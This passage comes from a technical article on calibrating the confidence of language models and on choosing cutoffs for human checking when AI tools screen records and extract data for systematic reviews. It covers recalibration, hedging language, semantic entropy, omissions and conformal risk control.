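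Recalibration can also do harm if the team keeps a cutoff of 0.5. After Platt scaling, no record in the example has a relevance probability above 0.31, so the team would exclude everything, including the nine relevant records that the model had kept. The probabilities are more accurate, but the cutoff is now too high, because a record with a 31% chance of being relevant is worth keeping.

The main benefit of recalibration is a better estimate of how many relevant studies the model has missed. The team can get this estimate by adding up the relevance probabilities of all the excluded records. In the example, Platt scaling lowers the total from 56 studies to 10, close to the actual 11. The scaling was fitted to these same records, so the estimate would usually be worse on new ones.

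*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) shows the value of a calibrated error estimate outside screening. A language model identified which lines of treatment patients had received, and people reviewed its answers in rounds. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.278 and made the remaining errors look more common than they were. The estimated error rate fell below 5% only after people had reviewed 84% of the patients, 21 percentage points later than the actual rate did. A team relying on stated confidence would therefore have reviewed about a fifth of the patients unnecessarily. With a calibrated estimate, the team could have known when to stop, but only if the calibration held among the patients nobody had reviewed. The same condition applies to screening, where labels from low-confidence records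 may reveal little about high-confidence ones.

### Why calibration can fail on the next review

A team would save a lot of labelling if it could recalibrate a model once and use the result on later reviews. One obstacle is that the share of relevant records varies between reviews. Suppose a team fits Platt scaling on a review where 27% of records are relevant and applies it to one where 1.6% are, the two extremes among the drug reviews mentioned earlier. Even if relevant and irrelevant records have the same score distributions in both reviews, the odds of relevance at any given score are about 23 times lower in the second. A record with a recalibrated probability of 0.50 would have a 4% chance of being relevant.

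If prevalence is the only difference, the team can fix this by subtracting ln(23), or about 3.1, from the intercept, but it has to estimate the new review's prevalence first. If a random sample of 200 records contains three relevant ones, the true prevalence could be from 0.3% to 4.3%, so the corrected probabilities would be very uncertain.

Reviews also differ in how hard their records are to judge. In the larger OLIVER review, the pair that found 39 of the 71 final studies missed 25 of the 47 published before 2010 but only 7 of the 24 published later. It missed 30 of the 55 studies behind a paywall and 2 of the 16 that were free to read. Godhwani and Benrimoh suggest that older abstracts contain less detail and that the models may have seen more of the free papers during training. Recall was much higher in the smaller review, where nearly all the final studies were recent and free to read.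 If exposure during training partly explains these differences, a team that recalibrates on an old review may get probabilities too optimistic for new papers.

Other tools for classifying medical research have similar problems. *Analysis of predictive performance and reliability of classifiers for quality assessment* (Šuster, Baldwin and Verspoor) found that the reliability of two systems for judging the quality of medical evidence varied considerably between medical areas. Zhou (2026) found that models for sorting papers by type performed worse on a second dataset. The kidney study measures this kind of loss as "calibration drift", which is ECE on the new data minus ECE on the original data. A review team could measure drift by labelling a small random sample from each new review, although a few hundred records can detect only large changes in ECE.

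### Adjusting for distance from the training topics

Chan and colleagues tried to predict how much correction a new review needs. Their paper, which JMIR AI accepted in December 2026, uses 8,608 systematic reviews with over 540,000 abstracts. *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource* (Chan, 2025) had described data on this scale, covering 51 areas of health and medical research. Chan and colleagues trained BERT and BioBERT to screen abstracts, then compared three kinds of temperature scaling. Both models are older and much smaller language models that classify text instead of writing it.

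The first recalibration method used one temperature for all records. The second, parameterized temperature scaling, let the temperature vary with the model's output. The third, a new method, gave each review its own temperature based on how far the review was from the training topics.

To measure that distance, they represented each review as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the content of a text, and compared it with the average embedding of the training data. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the training data vary in each direction. For embeddings *x* with training average *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, it is:

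distance = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

When each review is described by a single number, the distance is how many standard deviations that number is from the average of the training reviews. If the training reviews average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a review at 16 has a distance of 3. If the standard deviation is 6, the distance is only 1, because a review at 16 would not be unusual. A model is likely to be more overconfident on unfamiliar topics, so a distant review would presumably need a higher temperature.

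All three methods improved calibration. On topics like those in the training data, the single temperature worked best, while the parameterized version tended to overfit, learning chance patterns in the data used for fitting. On unfamiliar topics, the distance-based method had the lowest calibration errors. This is useful because a team can calculate the distance before anyone has labelled a record in the new review.

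The result may not hold for complete searches. The dataset has about 63 abstracts per review, whereas the survey cited earlier found a median of 3,585 records to screen. The dataset therefore probably leaves out most of the irrelevant records a search returns, which would make relevant ones more common than in practice. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't correct for that difference.

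Temperature scaling would be even harder to apply to prompted generative models. BERT models produce a score for each class that the method can use directly, but token probabilities are often unavailable from commercial generative models and uninformative after reasoning. A team could instead apply the formula to the confidence that a model writes, but tied values would stay tied, and a confidence of 1.00 would stay at 1.00 at any temperature because its log odds are infinite.

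The distance is also hard to measure because developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data. A team could instead measure how far a new review is from the reviews it used for recalibration. But a distance based on topic alone would not reflect differences in the written criteria, which a prompted model depends on heavily. The model's calibration could differ greatly between two reviews on the same topic if one has vaguer criteria.

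## Uncertainty expressed in free text

Recalibration adjusts numbers, but models often express doubt in words. A screening model may write that a study "might" meet the criteria, or a model extracting data may add that a paper is unclear about dropouts. A team has to turn this language into a score before using it to decide which outputs people check.

### How likely is "possibly"?

Readers disagree about what probability "possibly" conveys. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed speakers of seven languages 560 answers containing expressions of confidence. For each answer, people gave the lowest and highest probability they thought the AI model was expressing. The average range was 23 percentage points wide for an English expression and 29 for a Hindi one. Italian and Hindi speakers gave weak expressions higher probabilities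 than most others did, while Japanese speakers gave strong ones lower probabilities. The real spread may be larger, because the analysis left out six of the 70 people, whose ranges contradicted the intended strength of the clearest expressions.

Experts don't use these words accurately either. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) found that when radiologists wrote "possibly", they were right more often than the word suggests, and when they wrote "likely", they were right less often than it suggests. Radiologists also differed from one another in how they used the words.

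A model's wording is useful only if the model estimates its own accuracy well and picks words that match the estimate. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the choice of words. They gave nine models sets of 100 numbers representing another system's estimates of a risk, such as a flood, and had them choose one of seven labels from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's labels were off by only 0.08 on average from probabilities that experts had attached to them. Most of the other models, which were smaller, were off by 0.24 to 0.41. A strong model can therefore put a known probability into words, but in screening it has to estimate the probability itself.

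The models did worse when asked to describe how certain the estimate was. Nearly all of them kept choosing "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the numbers were, which looks like habitual hedging. However, the test was harsh, because even the most uncertain estimates had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so it would be reasonable to describe all of them in similar words.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of how models usually express uncertainty. Across 16 models and 10 datasets, it compared how firmly a model worded a statement with how consistently the model repeated it when asked again. The two matched poorly, and telling the models to express their uncertainty helped only slightly. More elaborate prompts, which told models to reflect on their confidence before answering, improved the match by up to 61%.

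### Many right wordings and partly right answers

Free text also makes it harder to use the probabilities behind the words. Suppose a model is asked how many people a trial randomised and gives a probability of 0.4 to "48 participants", 0.3 to "n = 48" and 0.2 to "forty-eight people". These add up to 0.9 for the same number, so the probability of any single answer understates the model's confidence. Averaging the token probabilities can overstate it, because routine wording can keep the average high even when the number itself has a low probability.

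Terranova and colleagues found that the best method depended on the question format. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities gave the best-calibrated confidence for 23 open models, followed by repeated sampling, hedges, and percentages that the models wrote. In a smaller test without answer options, hedges did better than average token probability, with an ECE of 0.49 against 0.54. Both errors are too high for either score to be used safely without correction.

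An answer can also be partly right. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, handles this by scoring structured outputs item by item. Suppose a paper contains eight facts the review needs, and the model extracts six items, five of them correct. Precision is 5/6 and recall is 5/8. The F1 score, which combines them, is 2 × 5 / (6 + 8), or 0.71, so the loss (1 − F1) is 0.29.

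Kotte tested six open-weight models on eight datasets. The models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the average loss ranged from 3% for filling in fixed fields to 80% for one set of open questions. The 80% may be too high, because the open questions were scored by exact match, which could count a right answer in different words as wrong. A team that scores extraction by exact match will likewise mistake some differences in wording for overconfidence.

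### Fixed labels and lists of hedging words

The simplest remedy is to have the model choose from a few labels, such as high, medium and low. This avoids arguments about what "possibly" means, but "medium" has no fixed probability either, so assigning it 0.5 is arbitrary. It is better to count the errors for each label in a sample where the correct answers are known. Three labels still allow only two cutoffs, and the model will probably label most exclusions "high".

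Another option is to let the model write freely and search its answer for hedging words. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha searched for ten expressions, including "might", "unclear", "borderline" and "possibly", but not "may", "perhaps" or "probably". Longer lists have gaps too. Terranova and colleagues compared their English expressions with a published list of hedges from research articles, and 67.5% contained a word from it. Some of the rest expressed high confidence, so they didn't belong on a list of hedges, but others were probably real hedges that the list missed.

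A word search also can't distinguish uncertainty about the model's decision from uncertainty about a study's findings. If the model's reason for excluding a record is "the abstract reports that the drug might reduce pain, but it has no control group", the search finds "might" and flags the record. The word refers to the drug's effect, and the model's confidence in its decision may be high.

### Measuring how often each phrase is right

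A team can measure how often the model is right when it uses a phrase, regardless of what the phrase means to people. If the model is right in 90% of the answers where it writes "fairly certain", then "fairly certain" gets a confidence of 0.9. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tried this with seven models on seven sets of questions. ECE averaged 8.2% when they measured the phrases on one part of a dataset and tested them on another part of the same dataset, but rose to 17.7% when they tested them on a different dataset. When the models wrote their confidence as a percentage, ECE was 16.6%.

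This comparison favours the phrases, because their confidence values came from labelled answers while the percentages were uncorrected. Yet GPT-4o's percentages were slightly better calibrated than its phrases, even within the same dataset (7.6% against 8.6%).

Even the ranking of the phrases by accuracy was unstable, with an average rank correlation between datasets of only 0.21. A phrase that marked a model's most reliable answers in one dataset could rank in the middle in another. A phrase's accuracy varied mostly with the difficulty of the questions, so a review team should expect to measure the phrases' accuracy again for every review.

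Screening also requires more labels than question answering does. Liu and colleagues analysed phrases that a model had used at least ten times. If all ten uses of "probably irrelevant" are right, the true accuracy could still be as low as 69%. A team choosing which exclusions to check needs to distinguish 98% accuracy from 99.8%, which takes hundreds of labelled uses of each phrase.

### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

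Repeated sampling can be adapted to free text by grouping answers by meaning before counting them. Suppose ten runs on the same paper give ten differently worded answers about the number randomised, of which seven mean 48, two mean 52 and one means 96. Counting exact wordings would show no agreement, but grouping by meaning shows 70% agreement on 48.

Semantic entropy summarises the spread across all the groups in one number. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, then:

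semantic entropy = −(sum over all groups of *p* × ln *p*)

In the example, the entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings, so a higher value is a reason to have a person check the item.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, measured confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. They sampled 20 answers per question from five open models, recalibrated the shares with Platt scaling, and had another model rewrite each answer with hedges that matched the new probability. This reduced the ECE of the wording by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions, compared with 42% to 51% when they started from token probabilities and 38% to 43% when they started from the original hedges. They used three language models in place of human readers, so people might not see the same improvement.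 A review team can skip the rewriting and apply its cutoff directly to the recalibrated probability.

The advantage of grouping by meaning depends on the task. Screening decisions have only two meanings, so grouping adds nothing. In the maths test described earlier, where answers are short, it did slightly worse than plain agreement. Grouping is more promising for extraction, but it can introduce errors. For example, it might group "48 randomised" with "48 analysed", which mean different things if some participants dropped out. Like plain agreement, semantic entropy misses an error that the model makes in every run.

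### Splitting a text into claims

One score for a whole paragraph can hide a doubtful statement among several safe ones. *MetaFaith* describes a way to score the statements separately. A second model splits the answer into claims, rates how firmly each is worded, and checks how many of 20 further answers support it. The answer's faithfulness is then:

faithfulness = 1 − average over all claims of |firmness of wording − share of sampled answers that agree|

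Suppose a model writes that a trial randomised 48 people, possibly at two sites. The first claim has a firmness of 1.0 and the second 0.5. If 19 of the 20 sampled answers support the first claim and six support the second, the gaps between firmness and support are 0.05 and 0.20. Faithfulness is one minus the mean gap, or 0.875.

The separate shares are more useful than the final score for choosing what to check. Based on them, a person would check the number of sites but perhaps not the number of participants. The faithfulness score could even be misleading, because it compares the wording with the model's consistency, not with the paper. If the model misreads 84 as 48 every time and reports it in firm wording, that claim gets a perfect score.

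The firmness ratings are also approximate. When a model rated short answers with added hedges, its ratings correlated at 0.67 with average human ratings of the same hedges. That seems good enough for comparing models but weak for setting a cutoff on individual claims.

### Asking the model to look again

In the test described earlier, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha asked a model to reconsider its unsure answers and reported that it never changed a decision. They counted an answer as unsure if the model labelled its confidence medium or low, or if its short reason contained a listed word. The share of records given a second pass averaged 22.2%, ranging from 6.5% in the review of ADHD drugs to 32.7% in the review of anti-inflammatory drugs.

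Their other results make the figure of zero doubtful. The first pass used the same prompt as their baseline, so if the second pass changed nothing, the final results should be about the same as the baseline's. But precision was higher than the baseline in all eight reviews. In the review of anti-inflammatory drugs, it rose from 12.0% to 14.3% while recall stayed at 100%, so about 55 of the 393 records moved from inclusion to exclusion. Runs can differ slightly even at a temperature of 0, but such differences would be unlikely to raise precision in all eight reviews.

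The reported token count is also inconsistent with a second call for 22% of records, which should have raised the average from 324 tokens per record to more than 400. The paper gives 323. The program may have recorded changed decisions and token counts incorrectly, though this is a guess.

Even if no decision changed, the test was unfair because the model never received the reviews' eligibility criteria. The prompt instead named the drug class and gave the number of records and the number included. Hedging is reasonable without knowing which patients or study designs count, and rereading the abstract doesn't supply that information. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha suggest that the model stuck to its earlier answer, but the second prompt repeated only its earlier confidence, not its decision or reasons.

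A second pass by the same model also can't show what a person would have found. To know that, we would need the number of errors in the escalated records, which the paper doesn't report. Based on the recall in each review, the baseline missed about 37 of the 369 relevant records. If hedging were unrelated to errors, the escalated records would contain about 8 of those 37, and a person would have to check nearly 1,600 records to find them. If the escalated records contained 30, hedging would be a very useful signal. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha have released all the model's responses, so the errors in the escalated records could be counted.

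Their AUC of 0.54 also doesn't show whether low confidence marks wrong exclusions, and neither do their figures for work saved. The AUC seems to have been calculated by ranking records by the confidence label, without reversing the scale for exclusions. The results for ADHD drugs confirm this. The work saved at 95% recall was 78%, so 95% of the relevant records were in the top 17% of the list. That ranking would give an AUC of at least about 0.79, but the reported AUC was 0.46. The work-saving figure came from a list with inclusions at the top and exclusions at the bottom, while the AUC was based on the confidence label alone.

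### A separate classifier for doubtful records

As an alternative, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha recommend letting a separate classifier decide which records are doubtful. Their classifier combines the text of each record with its links to similar records. It marks a record as "maybe" if the estimated probabilities of inclusion and exclusion are within 0.15 of each other, so that the relevance probability is between 0.425 and 0.575. A second test, meant to catch records whose text and neighbours suggested different decisions, never marked any.

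| Rule for marking a record | Share of records marked | Share of relevant records marked | Share of marked records that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance probability from 0.425 to 0.575 | 14.5% | 21.1% | 7.8% |
| Relevance probability from about 0.32 to 0.68 | 42.2% | 53.1% | 6.7% |

Marking 14.5% of records at random would include 14.5% of the relevant ones, so the classifier is only somewhat better than chance. Some of that advantage may come from pooling the reviews, if the classifier marked more records in reviews where relevant ones were common. The probabilities are also badly calibrated, because about half of the records in the narrow band should be relevant but only 7.8% were.

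In the experiment, the classifier's output went to the language model rather than to a person. Giving the model this output only for the marked records produced a recall of 0.92, compared with 0.91 without it, but the difference was not significant. Giving it the scores for every record increased the work saved by five percentage points.

Rahgozar and Mortezaagha also suggest having people check the marked records directly. If the 37 missed studies were marked as often as other relevant records, a person checking about 1,000 marked records would find about 8 of them, compared with 5 in a random sample of the same size. The classifier was trained on the correct labels for about four-fifths of each review's records. A team that had labelled that many would have little left to screen, and a classifier trained on fewer labels would probably do worse.

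### Flagging extracted data field by field

In data extraction, a team can set a separate confidence cutoff for each field. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, tested this on 1,000 official US drug labels rather than research papers. They used GPT-4.1 to extract items such as drug names and side effects, and scored confidence in each item as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which a single low-probability token can lower. They then used a conformal method, which picks a cutoff from labelled examples, to aim for an error rate of at most 5% among the accepted items in each section.

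| Section of the label | Items | ECE | Share sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0.012 | 0% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0.018 | 0% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 0.055 | 59.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 0.041 | 41.5% |
| Use in children | 1,954 | 0.214 | 100% |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Use in older people | 468 | 0.007 | 0% |

Overall, 97.7% of the items were correct, so a single cutoff for all sections would have accepted everything, including the section on use in children, where only 74% were correct. A review team could make the same mistake by pooling easy fields, such as country and year, with hard ones, such as standard deviations.

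Shrestha and Kim describe GPT-4.1 as underconfident on most sections of the labels, but their results show that it was overconfident on drug interactions. The accepted items in that section had confidence above 0.9999, and 94.8% were correct. Because the scores are so close to 1, a team must check more than half of the field when accuracy falls slightly short.

They also tested GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick on 100 chest X-ray reports that doctors had annotated. Both models were overconfident on these reports. The two models extracted about equally well, but with a target of 10% errors, the cutoffs sent 59% of GPT-4.1's items to a person and only 20% of Llama's. On the half of the data kept for testing, 12% to 13% of the accepted items were wrong, which was above the target.

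Both models did worst on findings that the radiologist had hedged with phrases like "cannot exclude". GPT-4.1 got only 31% of these items right, with an ECE of 0.53, and Llama got 44% right, with an ECE of 0.40. The method sent all of these items to a person. Research papers also contain hedged findings. For example, a model may read that a side effect was "possibly related" to a drug and record, with high confidence, that the drug caused it.

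### Risk-of-bias judgements

A risk-of-bias rating can itself express doubt. Raters choose "unclear" or "some concerns" when a paper gives too little detail, for example about how the researchers assigned treatments. If the detail is clearly missing, a model should answer "unclear" with high confidence. A search for hedging words would flag that answer but miss an unhedged "low risk" based on a misreading.

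The reference standard is also weaker than for extraction, because experts often disagree about these ratings. If they would split 60 to 40 on a paper, a well-calibrated model should assign a confidence of 0.6 to the majority rating, even if it makes no mistakes about the paper's content. Having one more person check that rating adds another opinion but may not resolve the disagreement.

Claim-level scoring may help with part of this. A team can ask the model for the facts behind its rating, with a quotation for each, and score those facts separately. A checker can tell in seconds whether the paper mentions sealed envelopes, but deciding whether they were enough to prevent bias still takes judgement.

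### Facts the model leaves out

Every score described so far applies to text the model wrote, so a cutoff can't flag an omission. If a summary doesn't mention that nine people stopped taking the drug because of side effects, it contains no token, phrase or claim about them to score. The sentences it does contain may all be correct and well calibrated. In the X-ray test, the models failed to reproduce 14% and 18% of the items doctors had marked. Some of these items were present with the wrong label or wording, but the rest were missing and so had no confidence score.

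Sampling more answers helps only if some of them mention the missing fact. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checks medical summaries more directly by starting from the source. A model reads each source sentence five times, each time rating how important it is and whether the summary covers it. Suppose it rates the sentence about the nine people as essential four times and relevant once. If essential counts as 1 and relevant as 0.5, the sentence's average importance is 0.9. If the model rates it as omitted (0) four times and partly covered (0.5) once, its average coverage is 0.1. CARE shows the sentence to the reader if its importance is above one cutoff and its coverage is below another.

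CARE also rates how well the source supports each summary sentence and flags those with little support. Bedi and colleagues set the cutoffs aiming for at most 15% of documents to contain an unsupported sentence that CARE didn't flag, and for at most 15% of a document's omissions, on average, to go unflagged. The two cutoffs for omissions, importance and coverage, have to be set together. When the researchers fixed the importance cutoff first and then added a coverage cutoff, 19% to 50% of omissions went unflagged.

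CARE met both targets on average in all five kinds of document, but the amount people had to read varied a lot. For summaries of biomedical articles, the kind closest to evidence synthesis, CARE flagged an average of one summary sentence per article and caught 86% of the unsupported sentences. To find omissions, however, it showed the reader 122 of the 169 sentences in an average article, which is not much less work than reading the whole article.

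One reason is that the summaries were about 13 times shorter than the articles, too short to include all of the 44% of source sentences that the reference labels counted as important omissions. GPT-5 produced those labels, using human-written summaries as a guide. Two doctors labelled a sample of the clinical documents and mostly agreed with GPT-5, though less so on omissions in short notes of doctor–patient conversations. They did not label any of the article summaries.

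Bedi and colleagues also had three clinicians do 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. Without the flags, the clinicians highlighted 50% of the omissions. With them, the clinicians and CARE together found 79%, but that figure counts every omission CARE displayed, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60%, which was not a significant improvement. Reviews took no longer with the flags. An automated check found that editing removed about as many omissions without CARE as with it.

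Data extraction has an advantage over summarising because the review team has already decided which facts matter. If the extraction form has a field for withdrawals, the model must enter a number or "not reported". "Not reported" is an answer, so it can have a confidence score, and a person can check it by searching the paper. But the form doesn't help when the model enters only some of a paper's results. If a trial measured blood pressure at weeks four and eight and the model records only week four, the field is filled and nothing looks wrong.

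## Choosing the cutoff for human checking

Once every record has a score, the team has to choose the score at which human checking begins. Suppose the scores are relevance probabilities, a person reads every record at or above the cutoff, and the model excludes the rest unread. The process then misses every relevant record below the cutoff. People also miss some of the relevant records they read, so the share of relevant records above the cutoff has to be slightly higher than the performance standard. If 97% of the relevant records are above the cutoff and the checker recognises 97% of those, the process keeps about 94%.

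A team can set the cutoff based on costs, a recall target, the time it has, or the shape of a curve. These approaches need very different amounts of labelled data, and only some need calibrated scores.

### Weighing a miss against a check

The cost rule is to check a record when

relevance probability × cost of a miss > cost of a check

The cutoff is therefore the burden of a check divided by the harm of a miss. If missing a study is 100 times as bad as reading one more abstract, the cutoff is 0.01. Madeyski and colleagues' default weight of 10 would give a cutoff of 0.1, but it compares a missed study with an unnecessary inclusion, which is usually worse than reading an abstract. The weight for a check should therefore be higher and the cutoff lower. This rule assumes that the checker always recognises a relevant record. If the checker recognises only 87% of relevant records, a check is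 less useful and the cutoff rises from 0.01 to 0.0115.

The rule depends completely on calibration near the cutoff. Suppose 1,000 records have a relevance probability of 0.005. The team expects five of them to be relevant and treats missing five studies as equivalent to 500 checks. Reading all the records would take 1,000 checks, so the team skips them. If 3% are in fact relevant, the team misses 30 studies, which is equivalent to 3,000 checks. In a review with 60 relevant studies, that is half of the evidence, yet a gap of 2.5 percentage points would hardly show on a reliability diagram.

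The team can test for this error before relying on the rule. If 3% of those records are relevant, a random sample of 100 has a 5% chance of containing none. To show that the share is below the cutoff of 0.01, the team needs a random sample of about 300 records with no relevant ones.

A fixed cost per miss is a simplification, since some studies would change the review's conclusion and others would not. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, replace it with the value of settling a decision. A person reads down a ranked list and continues only while

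probability that the next record has useful evidence × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

Suppose reviewers must decide whether to recommend a diagnostic test. A right decision scores 0.25, a wrong one scores −0.25, and each record they read subtracts 0.001. If the evidence so far gives a 50% chance that the test is good enough, deciding now scores 0 on average, and knowing the truth would raise that to 0.25. Reading the next record is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of revealing the truth. Once the reviewers are 98% sure, knowing the truth would add only 0.01, so the next record needs a chance above 10%.

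Fletcher and Stevenson tried this on 68 questions about diagnostic accuracy from past reviews, after calibrating the ranking scores on 67 others. Their rules generally gave more value for the reading done than rules aimed at recall, although reading a fixed number of records did best when weak evidence was enough to act on. One recall-based rule found every relevant study, but it required reading more than 6,000 records per question and had the lowest value. The comparison somewhat favours their rules because it scores them on what they try to maximise. Some readers of a published review also face other decisions, and the evidence for those may not be settled when the reviewers stop reading. The approach seems best suited to a rapid review that one organisation commissions for one decision.

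### Testing a preset cutoff against a recall target

A team that would rather not put a number on the harm of missing a relevant study can test whether its cutoff reaches a recall target. The team fixes the cutoff, has people label a random sample of all the records, and counts the relevant ones below the cutoff. The sample has to include records that the model would exclude. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the kept records alone cannot put any useful limit on the number of misses.

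If the true recall is exactly 95%, the chance that *n* relevant records are all above the cutoff is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59. A team that finds 59 relevant records in its sample, none of them below the cutoff, can therefore be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%. To allow one miss, the team needs the chance of zero or one misses to be at most 5%:

0.95ⁿ + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

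Allowing one miss requires 93 relevant records, and allowing two requires 124. The earlier figure of 72 for a tool that misses nothing is higher than 59 because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

These numbers count only relevant records. At a prevalence of 2%, the team would have to label about 2,950 records to find 59 relevant ones and about 4,650 to find 93. The median review cited earlier has fewer than 4,650 records in total, and 2,950 would be most of them.

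Small reviews need somewhat fewer labels because the sample includes a large share of the records. In the review with 2,000 records and 60 relevant ones, recall of 95% allows three misses, so the team has to rule out four or more. If four relevant records were below the cutoff, a sample containing 31 of the 60 would have slightly less than a 5% chance of including none of the four. But finding 31 relevant records means labelling about half of all the records, and the team does not know in advance that 60 are relevant. Certifying a cutoff at this level is practical mainly for very large searches.

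### Choosing the cutoff on the same sample

A cutoff chosen to give 95% recall on a labelled sample tends to give lower recall on the full set of records. Suppose the sample contains 40 relevant records, and the team sets the cutoff at the 38th highest score among them, so that recall in the sample is exactly 95%. The 40 records divide the complete list of relevant records, in order of score, into 41 stretches of equal average length, and only 38 of these are above the cutoff. The expected recall on the full set is therefore 38/41, or 92.7%, and the chance that actual recall is 95% or more is only about one in three.

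*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) describes this error in legal document review. Teams often stop reading as soon as their estimated recall reaches the goal, and on average their actual recall falls short of it. The remedy is to decide in advance which record in the sample will set the cutoff. If the sample has 59 relevant records, the cutoff is the lowest score among them, and if it has 93, the cutoff is the second lowest. The team can then be 95% confident of 95% recall even though the same sample sets the cutoff, because it made no choice after seeing the scores.

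The drawback is that a single odd record can set the cutoff. If the lowest-scoring relevant record has a vague abstract, or if someone labelled it relevant by mistake, the cutoff may fall so low that people have to read nearly all the records. Lewis and colleagues find that a larger sample usually saves more work than it adds, since the team can then ignore the lowest score. In one of their simulations, with a recall goal of 80%, the worst of 100 runs took 14 times as much reviewing with 14 relevant records in the sample as with 30.

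The benefit of labelling more records comes in steps. With a goal of 95%, a team with 92 relevant records still cannot allow any misses, even though it has labelled more records than a team with 59. The lowest score among its relevant records is also likely to be lower.

The team also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose it tests a preset cutoff on 59 relevant records, finds one miss, and extends the sample to 93 in the hope of finding no more. If the true recall is just under 95%, allowing this extension raises the chance of wrongly passing the cutoff from about 5% to 7.5%.

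A team that wants to compare several preset cutoffs can divide the permitted chance of error among them, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari do. Dividing 5% among five cutoffs gives each 1%, which raises the number of relevant records needed to approve a cutoff that misses none of them from 59 to 90. The team can also test the cutoffs in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stop at the first failure. Kotte uses this method for language model outputs, and it doesn't require dividing the permitted chance of error. If every cutoff fails, the team can use the labels to design a better one but needs new labels to test it.

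### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee with far fewer labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, define a loss for each labelled example and choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) × average loss + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

Here *n* is the number of labelled examples and *B* is the largest possible loss. To control recall, a team uses only the relevant records in its sample and gives each a loss of 1 if it is below the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The average loss is then misses / *n*, and *B* is 1. With a target of 5%, the condition becomes

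(misses + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.05

The team picks the highest cutoff that meets this condition.

The extra 1 stands for the next relevant record, whose score the team has not seen. Suppose the team could label that record too and choose the highest cutoff that misses at most 5% of all *n* + 1. If the records come in random order, the new one is as likely to be missed as any other, so its chance of being missed would be at most 5%. Without the label, the team counts the record as a miss in advance. The resulting cutoff is never higher than the one it would choose with the label, and lowering a cutoff cannot add misses, so the 5% limit still holds.

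With 19 relevant records, the condition allows no misses, because (0 + 1)/20 is exactly 0.05. With fewer than 19, no cutoff meets the condition, so the team has to check everything. The condition allows one miss with 39 or 40 relevant records, and two with 59.

The 5% is an average over all the samples a team could draw. Each team draws only one, and that sample may set the cutoff too high. The table shows how often this happens when the team allows as many misses as it can and the pool of relevant records is large.

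| Relevant records in the sample | Misses allowed by conformal risk control | Chance that true recall is below 95% | Misses allowed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 38% | no cutoff qualifies |
| 40 | 1 | 40% | no cutoff qualifies |
| 59 | 2 | 43% | 0 |
| 93 | 3 | 31% | 1 |

More labels mainly make the shortfalls smaller. With 19 relevant records, about one team in seven gets recall below 90%, and with 59, about one in 17 does. An organisation that runs hundreds of reviews might reasonably accept good average recall, but a team writing one review to support a drug guideline probably should not, because high recall in other reviews doesn't help the readers of this one.

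The guarantee holds for any score, calibrated or not. A poor ranking only lowers the cutoff, so people read more. Teams without access to token probabilities may lose little. In *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, Ashby, Nguyen and Luo reviewed 106 studies of conformal methods for language models and found that methods based on outside signals, such as agreement between repeated answers, tended to come closer to their targets than methods based on token probabilities. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and tasks.

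### Five per cent of what?

A 5% limit on lost studies means little unless the team states what the 5% is a percentage of. In the first example, the six lost studies are 10% of the relevant records but about 0.3% of either the exclusions or all the records. A model that excluded every record would lose all the relevant studies, but it would still meet a 5% limit on either of those two measures because the lost studies would be 3% of the records. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about chains of models in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*. If one model accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong, its errors are 20% of the questions it accepted but 2% of all the questions.

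In data extraction, the natural target is the error rate among the items that nobody checks. Kotte shows that when the model's overall error rate is above the target, even a perfect score cannot avoid a minimum amount of checking:

minimum share to check = (error rate − target) / (1 − target)

If the model gets 20% of the items wrong and the target is 5% among unchecked items, people have to check at least 15.8% of all items. The actual share will be higher because real scores also flag correct items. A team can estimate the minimum from a small labelled sample before choosing a cutoff.

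The standard conformal method requires that the loss never rise as the cutoff becomes more cautious, so it doesn't automatically apply to the error rate among accepted items. Misses meet this requirement because lowering the cutoff can only recover relevant records. The error rate can rise, however. If 100 items include one error and that error is among the ten most confident, accepting all 100 gives an error rate of 1%, while accepting only the top ten gives 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the requirement isn't met, their guarantee can fail by almost any amount.

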